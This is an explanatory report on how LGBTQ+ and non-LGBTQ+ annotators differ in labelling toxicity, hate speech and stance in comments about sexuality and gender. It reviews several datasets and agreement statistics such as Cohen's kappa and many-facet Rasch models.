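# How LGBTQ+ and non-LGBTQ+ annotators label comments about sexuality and gender

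## What are annotators asked to judge, and how is their disagreement measured?

Annotators read texts and assign each one a label from a fixed list, often for a few cents per text on a crowdsourcing website. Researchers and companies use the labels to train classifiers, programs that label new texts automatically, and online platforms use classifiers to find comments that a moderator should review. Several annotators usually read the same comment, and they often choose different labels when it concerns sexuality or gender. Some of these differences are related to whether the annotators are LGBTQ+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer or part of another sexual or gender minority), how they vote, and what they believe about the people under discussion. How large the differences appear depends on which comments the researchers chose, what they asked about them, and which statistic they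 computed.

### From posted comment to trained classifier

*Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) studies comments on YouTube videos from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. The researchers started with 333,032 videos and used two OpenAI language models to pick out the ones about LGBTQ+ people, which left 3,161 videos with 1,419,047 comments. They needed a few thousand of these comments for annotation, but a random sample would have included very few that supported LGBTQ+ people. When one researcher labelled 1,500 random comments, only 80 were supportive. The team therefore trained a classifier on those 1,500 labels, used it to search for more supportive comments, and checked the results by hand. The first batch for annotators combined 975 supportive comments found this way with 975 that the classifier had marked as not supportive. Two later batches of 900 each added comments that a newer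 classifier labelled negative or neutral with high confidence, and comments that it scored almost equally for two labels.

The final set of 3,750 comments therefore has a higher share of supportive and borderline comments than the comment sections it came from. This is sensible for training a classifier, but it means that the rate at which annotators disagree in such a dataset is weak evidence of how often they would disagree about comments in general.

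Pofcher and colleagues first wrote detailed guidelines with examples. These classify the marriage sentence as not supportive because it calls for a policy harmful to LGBTQ+ rights. A pilot with guidelines this detailed produced poor labels and low agreement, so the team asked the paid annotators simply to label each comment as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. The team recruited 375 annotators through Prolific, a website for research participants, and 98 of them said they were LGBTQ+. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labeled each comment, and each was paid ten cents a label.

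If two of the three annotators chose "negative" and the third chose "neutral", the stored label was "negative". All three chose differently for 11.3% of comments, and the team left these out of the combined data. It then trained two open language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, on the remaining comments, without the labels of annotators who had been outvoted.

Other datasets store the fraction of annotators who called a comment toxic. Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites, closed in 2017, and its roughly two million comments became a standard resource for research on toxicity. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten annotators saw each comment, and more than a hundred saw some of them. Researchers who use the dataset often convert the fraction into a single label. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) counts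 every comment at 0.5 or above as toxic, which covers 144,334 of 1,804,874 comments (8%). With ten annotators, one person's change of mind can move a comment across that threshold, and a comment that five people found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested whether annotators' identity affected their labels. They drew 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, of which a third mentioned LGBTQ people, a third mentioned African Americans, and a third mentioned neither. Three groups of American annotators took part, one LGBTQ, one African American, and a control group that was neither, and five people from each group labelled every comment. All the annotators had first scored at least 75% on a 50-question screening test. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the two minorities out of the test to avoid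 teaching annotators a right answer on the point under study. Even so, a test of this kind selects people who already agree about ordinary cases, so the study may understate how much unscreened annotators would disagree.

### Four questions about one comment

Goyal and colleagues asked about toxicity, which they define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "likely to make people leave a discussion". Annotators answered on a four-point scale: very toxic, toxic, unsure, not toxic. They also judged whether a comment was an insult, a threat, profanity or an identity attack, meaning a negative or hateful comment targeting someone because of their identity. A comment can be toxic without being an identity attack, as when one reader calls another an idiot.

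Hate speech is narrower than toxicity, but there is no agreed boundary for it. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) defines it by the link between a remark's negativity and its target's membership of a group. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled posts in African languages, uses a definition under which hate speech "expresses hate or encourages violence" on grounds that include gender and sexual orientation. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) gathered 98 definitions from academic papers, laws and platform rules. With the help of ten researchers in the field, they sorted the elements of these definitions into eight groups, including the speaker, target, content, context, intention and impact. An annotator asked only "Is this hate speech?" has to decide which of these elements matters most.

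Pofcher and colleagues instead asked annotators to judge a comment's stance towards LGBTQ+ people. Their positive label, which they also call hope speech, covers support, advocacy and acceptance. Their negative label covers "opposition, discrimination, or hostility", whether or not the writer is rude.

The marriage sentence shows why an answer to one question cannot stand in for an answer to another. It contains no insult, threat or swear word, so an annotator who judges toxicity by tone will not label it toxic. An annotator who applies the definition literally, and imagines a gay reader closing the page, may label it toxic. On hate speech, an annotator who looks for hateful intention may find only a religious conviction, while one who looks at impact finds a demand to take away a legal right. Annotators have much less room to disagree about stance, since the sentence opposes same-sex marriage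 and opposition is enough for "negative".

The same label can mean different things in different datasets. In *AfriHate*, "neutral" means free of hate, abuse and offensive language, and the marriage sentence could reasonably receive that label. For Pofcher and colleagues, "neutral" means that a comment concerns LGBTQ+ issues without taking a side, and the marriage sentence plainly takes one. An annotator could therefore consistently call it neutral under the first definition but not the second. Conversely, the detailed guidelines give "Homophobes need to be stopped" as an example of hope speech, though some annotators would surely call it disrespectful.

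A test by Pofcher and colleagues gives a rough measure of how far the questions diverge. They ran two existing programs, a toxicity detector and a hate speech detector, on comments with stance labels and checked how well each picked out the negative ones. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged comments that are truly negative with the share of negative comments that the program flags. The toxicity detector scored 0.129 and the hate speech detector 0.258, against 0.684 for the team's own best model. The test set held only 250 comments, from a batch in which about 8% were negative, so each score rests on some twenty negative comments. The detectors were also trained on other kinds of text, which would lower their scores even if the questions were identical. Still, the gap is wide, and the researchers' explanation that people often express disapproval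 of LGBTQ+ people without overt abuse is plausible.

Small changes in a question's wording also matter. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators judged the same items by answering either a factual question (does this outfit match the description?) or a question about a rule (does it break a dress code that prohibits outfits matching the description?). Annotators were less willing to say that an item broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibited. They may likewise be less willing to label a comment "toxic" if they expect the label to get it deleted.

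### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of comments that two annotators label the same way. This share is misleadingly high when one label is common. If 92% of comments are harmless, two people who label everything "harmless" without reading will agree every time. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, does this for two annotators:

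κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of comments on which the two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every label at the same rate as before but assigned labels without regard to the comment. *p*ₑ is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two annotators' rates of using that label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

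Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labels per comment, and different people may label different comments. For each comment, it takes the share of annotator pairs who agree. A comment with two "negative" labels and one "neutral" label has three pairs, one of which agrees, so it scores a third. The average score over all comments replaces *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is calculated from the overall frequency of each label. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when labels are missing or the number of annotators varies, and it can treat "very toxic" against "toxic" as a smaller disagreement than "very toxic" against "not toxic".

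Agreement scores in this field are usually modest. Pofcher and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.431 for their four labels, which rises to 0.485 when they merge the labels into "hope speech" and "everything else". Sang and Stanton cite a study of hateful posts with an alpha of 0.29, even though its annotators had seen Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, and another in which two professional moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46. These figures come from different texts, questions and formulas, so they should not be ranked against one another. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that agreement on the same posts can also change a great deal depending on whether the instructions demand or discourage uniform labels. They add that when annotators are free to follow their own judgement, a low kappa indicates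 a subjective task and does not prove bad work.

The formula also works for two groups if each has a single verdict per comment, for example by majority vote. Suppose groups A and B each mark 30 out of 100 comments as hostile, with 20 comments on both lists. Then 10 comments are marked hostile only by A, 10 only by B, and 60 by neither. The groups agree on 20 + 60 comments, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. By chance they would both say "hostile" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of cases and both say "not hostile" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so *p*ₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

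Both groups mark 30% of the comments as hostile, so their averages are identical, but a third of the comments that each group marks as hostile are acceptable to the other. The table compares this case with three others that use the same 100 comments.

| Case | Hostile to A | Hostile to B | Hostile to both | *p*ₒ | *p*ₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical lists | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
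| The worked example | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Overlap no better than chance | 30 | 30 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| B more lenient, no other difference | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

In the first three rows, the averages are equal while kappa ranges from 1 to 0. In the last row, the averages differ by ten points, yet kappa is higher than in the worked example because A finds every comment hostile that B does. Kappa also depends on how common hostility is. If each group marked only 8 comments in 100 as hostile, about the toxic share in Civil Comments, and both groups marked 4 of the same comments, they would agree on 92% of comments and kappa would be about 0.46.

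### Severity, particular comments and disagreement inside a group

A gap in average severity means one group is more likely than the other to give hostile labels across the whole set of comments. Researchers often report this gap as an odds ratio. The odds of a label are the probability that an annotator gives it divided by the probability that the annotator does not. The odds ratio is the first group's odds divided by the second's, so 1 means no difference and a value below 1 means the first group is less likely to give the label.

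Goyal and colleagues estimated that the odds of a more toxic rating were 0.957 times as high in the control group as in the LGBTQ group. If LGBTQ annotators called 30% of comments toxic, the control group would call about 29.1% toxic. With hundreds of thousands of labels, even a difference this small is statistically significant, which means only that chance is unlikely to explain it.

On 12.5% of individual comments, the average ratings of the LGBTQ and control groups differed by at least one full point on the four-point scale. The differences ran in both directions to a similar extent, so they mostly cancelled out in the overall average. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, because each average comes from only five people, and two sets of five from the same group would sometimes differ by that much too. The 12.5% should be compared with how often that happens.

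Pofcher and colleagues had two annotators of the same party label part of their data. Pairs of Republicans reached a kappa of 0.368, so they agreed with each other less than they did with Democrats (0.408). Someone who saw only the second figure might attribute the disagreement to party. A low kappa between LGBTQ+ and other annotators likewise needs to be compared with the kappa within each group before it can count as evidence that the two groups read comments differently.

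### Error or point of view

Researchers differ on how to interpret disagreement between annotators, and the older view treats it as error. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from patient records, where several observers may record different answers to the same question. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, identify this method as the foundation of many later ones and describe its central assumption that every item has one hidden true label, which each annotator reports with a personal pattern of mistakes.

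The calculation starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the most common choice for each item. It compares each annotator's labels with that guess to estimate how often that annotator chooses "hostile" when the true label is "not hostile", and the reverse. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to the annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

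This calculation works very well for a patient's record, but it can discount a well-informed minority on comments like the marriage sentence. Suppose one gay annotator and four straight ones label many such comments, and only the gay annotator finds them hostile. The calculation will probably treat "not hostile" as the correct label and the gay annotator's labels as false alarms, so that person's "hostile" labels will count for less on other comments too. Fleisig and colleagues trace the problem to two meanings of "bias". An annotator far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If the annotator belongs to the community under discussion and knows more about it, the group's average may be what reflects prejudice.

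Perspectivism is the view that differing labels on subjective tasks can be legitimate readings, and that researchers should keep them. An early source is *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), which called the single correct answer a myth and disagreement a signal. The evidence came from medical sentences. Annotators all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first treatment for typhus expresses the relation "treats". They split over a sentence about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were scarce, which only hints at that relation. Their disagreement helped identify the vague sentence, but the experiment did not test whether groups of people read differently. Aroyo and Welty also treated workers who regularly disagreed with everyone as low quality, so they did not accept every label.

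Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, named the position perspectivism and distinguished a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivism collects many labels per item and then reduces them to one, usually by majority vote. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training and testing, for instance as soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each option. They extend the argument to medicine, citing a kappa of 0.25 among doctors grading ovarian cancer slides. This example can also count against keeping every label, because a tumour may well have a correct grade that many of the doctors missed.

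Treating disagreement as error is also partly justified on subjective tasks. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. An annotator who labels the same comment differently on two occasions is not expressing two perspectives. Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivists need ways to remove careless work without removing dissent, and mention control items on which no attentive reader could reasonably disagree.

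The older view of disagreement as noise still seems to prevail in practice. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that annotators' disagreement is still treated this way. The review is interpretive, has openly political aims, and covers papers selected for their attention to annotation. It does not estimate how common the practice is across the field.

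Much of the disagreement between annotators depends on what they are asked. An annotator who reads hastily can be wrong about whether a comment opposes same-sex marriage. But when asked whether the comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, a gay annotator and a straight one may each predict correctly for themselves and still give different labels.

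## How far apart are the two groups, and which one sees more hostility?

Results differ on which group sees more hostility. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment with news comments, LGBTQ annotators chose hostile labels slightly more often than the control group. The difference was larger, and in the same direction, in a survey about general social media comments. But in a dataset of short statements about minorities, non-LGBTQ+ annotators gave higher toxicity ratings. A large corpus of hate speech labels contains both patterns, depending on which LGBTQ+ annotators and which comments researchers compare.

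### Small differences on news comments

Goyal and colleagues had five annotators from each of the three groups label every comment, which produced 382,500 sets of labels. An outside company recruited the annotators, who were 18 to 35 years old, and put each person in only one group, so a gay African American annotator counted towards only one of the two minority groups. The researchers kept the material fairly mild to protect the annotators. Only 30% of the comments scored above 0.6 on Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments from 0 to 1.

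The researchers used a regression to estimate a control annotator's odds of choosing each label relative to an LGBTQ annotator's. The last column of the table gives the share of comments on which the two groups' average ratings differed by at least one point.

| Label | Odds ratio, control to LGBTQ | 95% confidence interval | Comments with a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.939–0.976 | 12.5% |
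| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.886–0.925 | 6.2% |
| Insult | 0.930 | 0.912–0.948 | 8.5% |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.932–0.982 | 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.784–0.858 | 0.4% |

All five odds ratios are below 1, so the control group was less likely to choose each hostile label, but the differences are small. If LGBTQ annotators saw an identity attack in 20% of comments, their odds would be 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.905 gives 0.226 for the control group, or a rate of about 18.5%. For toxicity, a 20% rate among LGBTQ annotators would correspond to about 19.3% in the control group. The ratio is lowest for threats, but annotators rarely see them. If LGBTQ annotators found a threat in 1% of comments, the control group would find one in about 0.82%, a difference of fewer than two comments in a thousand.

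The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because each annotator labelled many comments and a few unusually severe people can raise a whole group's average. A regression can account for this by estimating each annotator's severity separately, but the toxicity model had only three coefficients, too few to do that for hundreds of annotators.

The researchers wanted to know whether the groups differ on comments related to the LGBTQ community, but the odds ratios also reflect other comments. They ran the regression on all 25,500 comments, of which only 8,500 came from the LGBTQ sample. If the whole difference in toxicity arose on those 8,500 comments, the odds ratio there would be roughly 0.88, and a rate of 20% among LGBTQ annotators would correspond to about 18% in the control group. The groups may also differ in one direction on LGBTQ-related comments and in the other on the rest,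 with the two differences partly canceling out. All the individual labels are public, so other researchers could run the regression on the LGBTQ-related comments alone.

The direction of the difference can vary with the label, as it did for African American annotators. The control group was less likely than they were to see threats (0.714) but more likely to see insults (1.066). The difference for toxicity was too small to distinguish from chance (0.986).

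### Large gaps on individual comments

One comment in eight had a large gap on toxicity, so the table's last column gives a different impression from the odds ratios. The share is higher for toxicity than for the other labels partly because toxicity was rated on a four-point scale and the others on three-point scales. If ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings from two sets of five people in the same group would differ by at least a full point more than a tenth of the time by chance alone.

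Of the comments with a large gap between the two groups' average toxicity ratings, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the averages were identical. Goyal and colleagues take this as a reason to have members of the group label such comments. The difference suggests that disagreement concentrates on comments about identity, but the comparison is weakened because averages are most likely to be identical when nobody objects to a comment at all. If comments about identity also divide people within each group, they will produce more large gaps by chance, even when the groups do not differ. And since the researchers selected two thirds of all the comments for mentioning LGBTQ people or African Americans, 71% is not much more than they would get by picking comments at random.

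The control group's average rating was on the toxic side of the scale for slightly more of the large-gap comments than the LGBTQ group's was (6.6% versus 5.3%). Goyal and colleagues present these figures as shares of the large-gap comments, but they make more sense as shares of all comments. The scale's highest score is 1, for "not toxic", and 0 means "unsure", so two averages can't be a full point apart unless the lower one is at 0 or below. Nearly every large-gap comment should therefore be toxic to at least one group, and 6.6% and 5.3% add up to almost 12.5%, the share of all comments that had large gaps.

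On either reading, the control group more often gave these comments the harsher rating, although it was slightly more lenient overall in the regression. Both can be true if LGBTQ annotators were slightly harsher on many comments where the gap was small. Some of the widest gaps are on comments defending gay people, which control annotators called toxic and LGBTQ annotators did not.

### A larger difference on general comments

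*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 17,280 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 16% of them identified as LGBTQ+. Each participant rated 20 of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers counted ratings of "moderately toxic" and above as toxic.

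The odds that a survey participant rated a comment toxic were 1.644 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others. If other participants called 20% of comments toxic, LGBTQ+ participants would call about 29% toxic. With the odds ratio from Goyal and colleagues, 20% in the control group would correspond to only 20.7% among LGBTQ annotators. LGBTQ+ survey participants were also more likely to choose every subcategory of toxicity. The largest difference was for threats (odds ratio 1.865), which also had the largest relative difference on the news comments.

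This regression controlled for characteristics including age, gender, race, religion, education, political affiliation and experience of harassment. Participants who had been targets of toxic content had 1.483 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, but the difference between LGBTQ+ people and others remained after controlling for this. Those who had seen other people attacked had lower odds (0.780 times), which Kumar and colleagues suggest may be a sign of desensitisation.

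The survey's comments covered all kinds of subjects, so it does not show how LGBTQ+ people read comments about themselves. The researchers chose comments by Perspective score, taking more from the score ranges where people in a pilot study had agreed least. Their result is therefore best understood as a difference in how severely the two groups judge contested comments in general.

Two features of the studies may explain why the difference is so much larger in the survey. Goyal and colleagues' screening test showed candidates an explanation whenever they gave a wrong answer, which would have taught both groups a common standard, while the survey participants mostly relied on their own standards. The regression on the news comments also did not adjust for religion, which had one of the strongest effects in the survey. People who called religion very important had 1.840 times the odds of those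 who called it unimportant, so a devout straight participant could be about as severe as a secular gay one. LGBTQ+ Americans are less religious on average than other Americans, so not adjusting for religion would tend to make the difference look smaller.

### Out-group annotators with higher ratings

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how annotators labeled statements about eight groups, including LGBTQ+ people. They started with 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written text about minorities. For each statement, they had the language model GPT-4o write a harmful and a harmless conversation, with an earlier comment and a reply. After they removed poor conversations, the dataset had 6,822 posts, 945 of them about LGBTQ+ people.

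The researchers recruited 828 annotators in the United States through Prolific. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated how toxic each post would be to the target group, from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and an average above 3 counted as toxic. A straight annotator rating a statement about lesbians therefore had to judge how it would affect lesbians, while a lesbian annotator could consult her own reaction.

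Out-group annotators gave higher ratings than in-group annotators to posts about LGBTQ+ people, Black people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Suvarna and colleagues also classified disagreements as "missed harm" when only the in-group found a post toxic and "amplified harm" when only the out-group did. Amplified harm was more common for posts about LGBTQ+ people. These posts and those about Black people had the highest total rate of disagreement.

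Across all eight groups, in-group and out-group annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts, a figure that includes ordinary disagreement between individuals. Agreement among all six annotators was lowest for the LGBTQ+ posts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30. The excess of amplified over missed harm is better evidence of a difference between the two groups, because chance would produce about as much of one as of the other if the groups were equally severe.

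A surrounding conversation increased disagreement between the two groups on LGBTQ+ posts. It reduced missed harm, so amplified harm must have risen. But for posts about Asian and Black people, a conversation reduced disagreement.

Suvarna and colleagues suggest that outsiders overestimate harm because Americans have become more sensitive to hostility towards groups such as LGBTQ+ people. This explanation assumes that the in-group's ratings are correct, and the researchers treat them as the standard. The ratings would look the same if LGBTQ+ annotators had grown used to remarks that outsiders still notice. Such desensitisation would fit the lower odds among survey participants who had seen others attacked, but the survey also found that LGBTQ+ people were more severe in general, which counts against it.

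Complaints about outsiders who find harm in harmless material also appear in *Queering the Audits* (2026), a study in which queer participants examined how AI systems affect their communities. Participants described annotators who labelled drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful while similar heterosexual content passed. They attributed this to hostility in some cases and to unfamiliarity with queer culture in others. This evidence comes from participants' accounts, not from a count of labels.

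### Separating a severe annotator from a hateful comment

When each annotator reads only a few comments, it is hard to tell whether someone who calls most of them hateful judges severely or received an unusually hateful batch. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, addressed this with a statistical model and a dataset designed for it, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The corpus contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults a group, whether it calls for violence and whether it is hate speech. They also marked which groups it targets.

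In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), each annotator received 26 comments, including six from a shared set of 70 that ranged from supportive messages to calls for genocide. Because everyone labelled some comments from this set, the model can compare people who otherwise read different ones.

The method is a many-facet Rasch model, an extension of a technique for scoring tests. It predicts how likely an annotator is to choose one answer over the answer just below it on the scale:

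log(*p*ₙᵢⱼₖ / *p*ₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here *p*ₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that annotator *j* gives comment *n* the answer *k* on question *i*, and a higher answer always means more hatefulness. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of answer *k* against answer *k* − 1. The terms on the right are:

- θₙ, the hatefulness of the comment.
- δᵢ, the difficulty of the question. It is high for the question about genocide, because few comments go that far.
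- αⱼ, the annotator's threshold for giving a hateful answer.
- τₖ, the difficulty of moving up to answer *k* from the one below.

The researchers call αⱼ "severity", but an annotator with a high αⱼ gives fewer hateful labels. Elsewhere in this report, a more severe annotator gives more hateful labels, so "threshold" is the clearer name for αⱼ.

Suppose a comment has θ = 1, and δ and τ are both 0. An annotator with a threshold of 0 has odds of *e*¹, or 2.72, of choosing the higher of the two answers, and will choose it 73% of the time. For an annotator with a threshold of 0.5, the odds are *e*⁰·⁵, or 1.65, and the share is 62%. The model estimates all the terms together from all the labels, so an annotator does not appear severe just because they received many hateful comments.

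Before the analysis, the team removed annotators who answered too erratically or too uniformly, had extreme thresholds, or finished too quickly. This left 8,472 of 11,143 annotators and 39,565 of 50,070 comments. Like the screening test for the news comments, this filter may make groups look more alike than they are.

### Severity towards particular targets

The basic model gives each annotator one threshold for all comments, so it cannot show whether someone is more severe when a comment targets a particular group. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) therefore fitted the model separately to comments that target Black people and comments that target white people. They subtracted each annotator's threshold for the Black-targeting comments from the one for the white-targeting comments and called the difference the annotator's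 lean. Someone who finds nearly everything hateful has a low threshold for both and a lean close to zero.

Black annotators had a median lean of 0.35, so their odds of rating a comment as more hateful were about 1.42 times as high (*e*⁰·³⁵) when it targeted a Black person as when it targeted a white person. For white annotators the figure was 0.97. Queer annotators also leaned further towards rating comments that targeted Black people as more hateful than straight annotators did, and liberals leaned further than conservatives.

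Sachdeva and colleagues repeated the analysis for comments about women and men and about liberals and conservatives. Queer and straight annotators differed clearly on the comments about political groups. The researchers conclude that annotators tend to be more sensitive to comments about their own group, but they did not compare queer and straight annotators on comments that target LGBTQ people. The higher out-group ratings in *ModelCitizens* suggest that their conclusion may not hold for those comments.

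A difference between annotator groups can be reliable but small. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) used 44,813 labels from the corpus, all on comments about people of colour, to test whether the wording associated with high hate speech scores differs between white annotators and annotators of colour. It does, but the difference explained only about 1.9% of the variation not explained by the pattern both groups share. The study did not examine sexual orientation.

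### Gay, lesbian and transgender annotators in the same corpus

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, compared annotators by sexual orientation and gender identity, including on comments about LGBTQ people. They used only annotators' answers to the survey's final question, which was whether a comment was hate speech (yes, no or unsure). For each comment, they paired the label from an annotator in a given group with labels from people outside that group.

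Let *H* be the number of pairs in which the group member gave the more hateful label, and *L* the number in which the other person did. The researchers then calculate two quantities:

intensity = (*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*)

prevalence = (*H* + *L*) / all pairs

Prevalence shows how often pairs disagree, and intensity shows which side is more severe when they do, on a scale from −1 to 1. If 20 out of 100 pairs disagree and the group member gives the more hateful label in 15 of them, prevalence is 0.2 and intensity is (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5. A high intensity with a low prevalence means that a group is consistently more severe, but on few comments. Giorgi and colleagues call the two directions "overestimation" and "underestimation", but stress that these terms are relative because there is no correct label to compare with.

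The researchers first compared annotators who belong to the group a comment targets (in-group) with those who don't (out-group). The two differed to a statistically significant degree on 16 of 29 characteristics, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. In-group annotators were more severe on 10 of these and more lenient on 6, so being in the target group does not reliably make people more severe. Most of the differences were mild, with an intensity between −0.25 and 0.25. Some results for transgender annotators and targets were exceptions, with both high intensity and a prevalence above 0.4.

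Across target groups, gay annotators and transgender women tended to rate comments as more hateful than other annotators did, while lesbian annotators, transgender men and non-binary people tended to rate them as less hateful. Transgender women were especially likely to see hate in comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people. An average over all LGBTQ+ annotators would therefore depend on how many annotators from each subgroup a study recruits.

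Men were also much more likely than other annotators to see hate in comments about gay people, with an intensity of 0.74, even though they were among the more lenient annotators in general. Some of these men are gay, but most annotators in the corpus are straight, so this looks more like the amplified harm in *ModelCitizens* than in-group sensitivity.

Several of these findings may be based on few people. The corpus has 6,727 straight annotators, 727 bisexual ones and 308 gay ones. The published counts do not list lesbians separately, so they were presumably women counted among those 308. There are 59 non-binary annotators, and the counts allow for about 67 transgender annotators of any gender.

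Giorgi and colleagues report 4,880 labels for transgender women on comments about gay people, but their procedure counts pairs of labels, which can make a small group look larger. Several hundred people labelled each of the 70 shared comments, so one transgender woman's label on one of them is counted in several hundred pairs. The comparisons rely on only a few dozen people, so the result for transgender women could change considerably with a different sample.

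In the corpus, the word "gay" was a stronger sign of a hateful label among straight annotators than among bisexual, gay or other annotators, according to *Variationist* (2024), which introduces software for finding such patterns. One explanation in the paper is that straight annotators sometimes use the word as a shortcut. That would lead them to label some harmless comments hateful. However, the comparison is a demonstration of the software, and annotators may have seen the word in different comments.

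### What could reverse the direction?

The studies differ in their texts, questions and annotators all at once.

| Study | Texts | Question | More hostile labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | News comments, a third of them about LGBTQ people | Is it likely to make people leave a discussion? | LGBTQ annotators, by a small margin |
| Kumar and colleagues | Social media comments on any subject | How toxic is it? | LGBTQ+ annotators |
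| Suvarna and colleagues | Machine-written statements about LGBTQ+ people | Is it toxic to the target group? | Non-LGBTQ+ annotators |
| Giorgi and colleagues | Social media comments that target a group | Is it hate speech? | Different sides for different LGBTQ+ subgroups |

The question may have affected the ratings, because non-LGBTQ+ annotators in *ModelCitizens* had to guess how a statement would affect other people, and a cautious person may guess too high. But caution alone should have raised out-group ratings for every target group. Out-group annotators gave lower ratings for posts about Asian people, and missed and amplified harm were roughly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, even though the question, scale and recruitment website were the same throughout. At most, then, the question allowed people to apply different assumptions to different groups, such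 as a belief that LGBTQ+ people are easily hurt and Asian people are not.

There is better evidence that the choice of texts matters. When the same people answered the same question about the news comments, the LGBTQ group was slightly more severe over the whole set, but the control group was more often the more severe one on comments where the two groups differed widely. The texts also limit which disagreements can occur. Out-group annotators can miss harm only if a text contains hostility that is easy to overlook, and they can overstate it only if the text seems harmless to the in-group.

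Some researchers choose texts with such disagreements in mind. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) collected posts that contain no slurs or threats and that look like policy concerns or factual claims to readers unfamiliar with the subject. This selection makes missed harm likely, and the paper warns readers to treat its effects as an upper limit for ordinary collections. A set of mostly harmless statements would instead give out-group annotators many chances to see harm where the in-group does not.

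Only 33.9% of the LGBTQ+ posts in *ModelCitizens* count as toxic, but the share of toxic posts does not by itself explain whether amplified or missed harm is more common. Posts about Black people had the highest share of toxic content, 48.1%, and still showed more amplified than missed harm. Posts about Asian people had almost as high a share, 45.0%, but showed more missed harm. The direction must also depend on what the posts say about each group and what outsiders believe about that group.

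The mix of annotators is another possible cause. If gay annotators tend to be more severe than average and lesbian annotators less severe, an LGBTQ+ sample could be more or less severe than the same control group, depending on its proportions of each. Differences in annotators' politics could have a similar effect, and neither Goyal and colleagues nor Suvarna and colleagues adjusted their comparisons for politics.

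The opposite results could also come from two separate tendencies. LGBTQ+ annotators may be more severe about online hostility in general, as in the survey, but more willing to accept harmless talk about LGBTQ+ people. They would then give higher ratings to comments on general subjects, lower ratings to mostly harmless statements about themselves, and similar ratings to a mixture of the two. This matches the three studies of toxicity, but it does not fit well with the transgender women in the hate speech corpus, who were especially severe on comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Researchers could test the explanation directly with the public labels for the news comments. If it is right, the LGBTQ group should be clearly more severe than the control group on the 17,000 comments from the other two samples, and equally or less severe on harmless comments within the LGBTQ sample.

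## Where do they differ on supportive, hostile, neutral and irrelevant comments?

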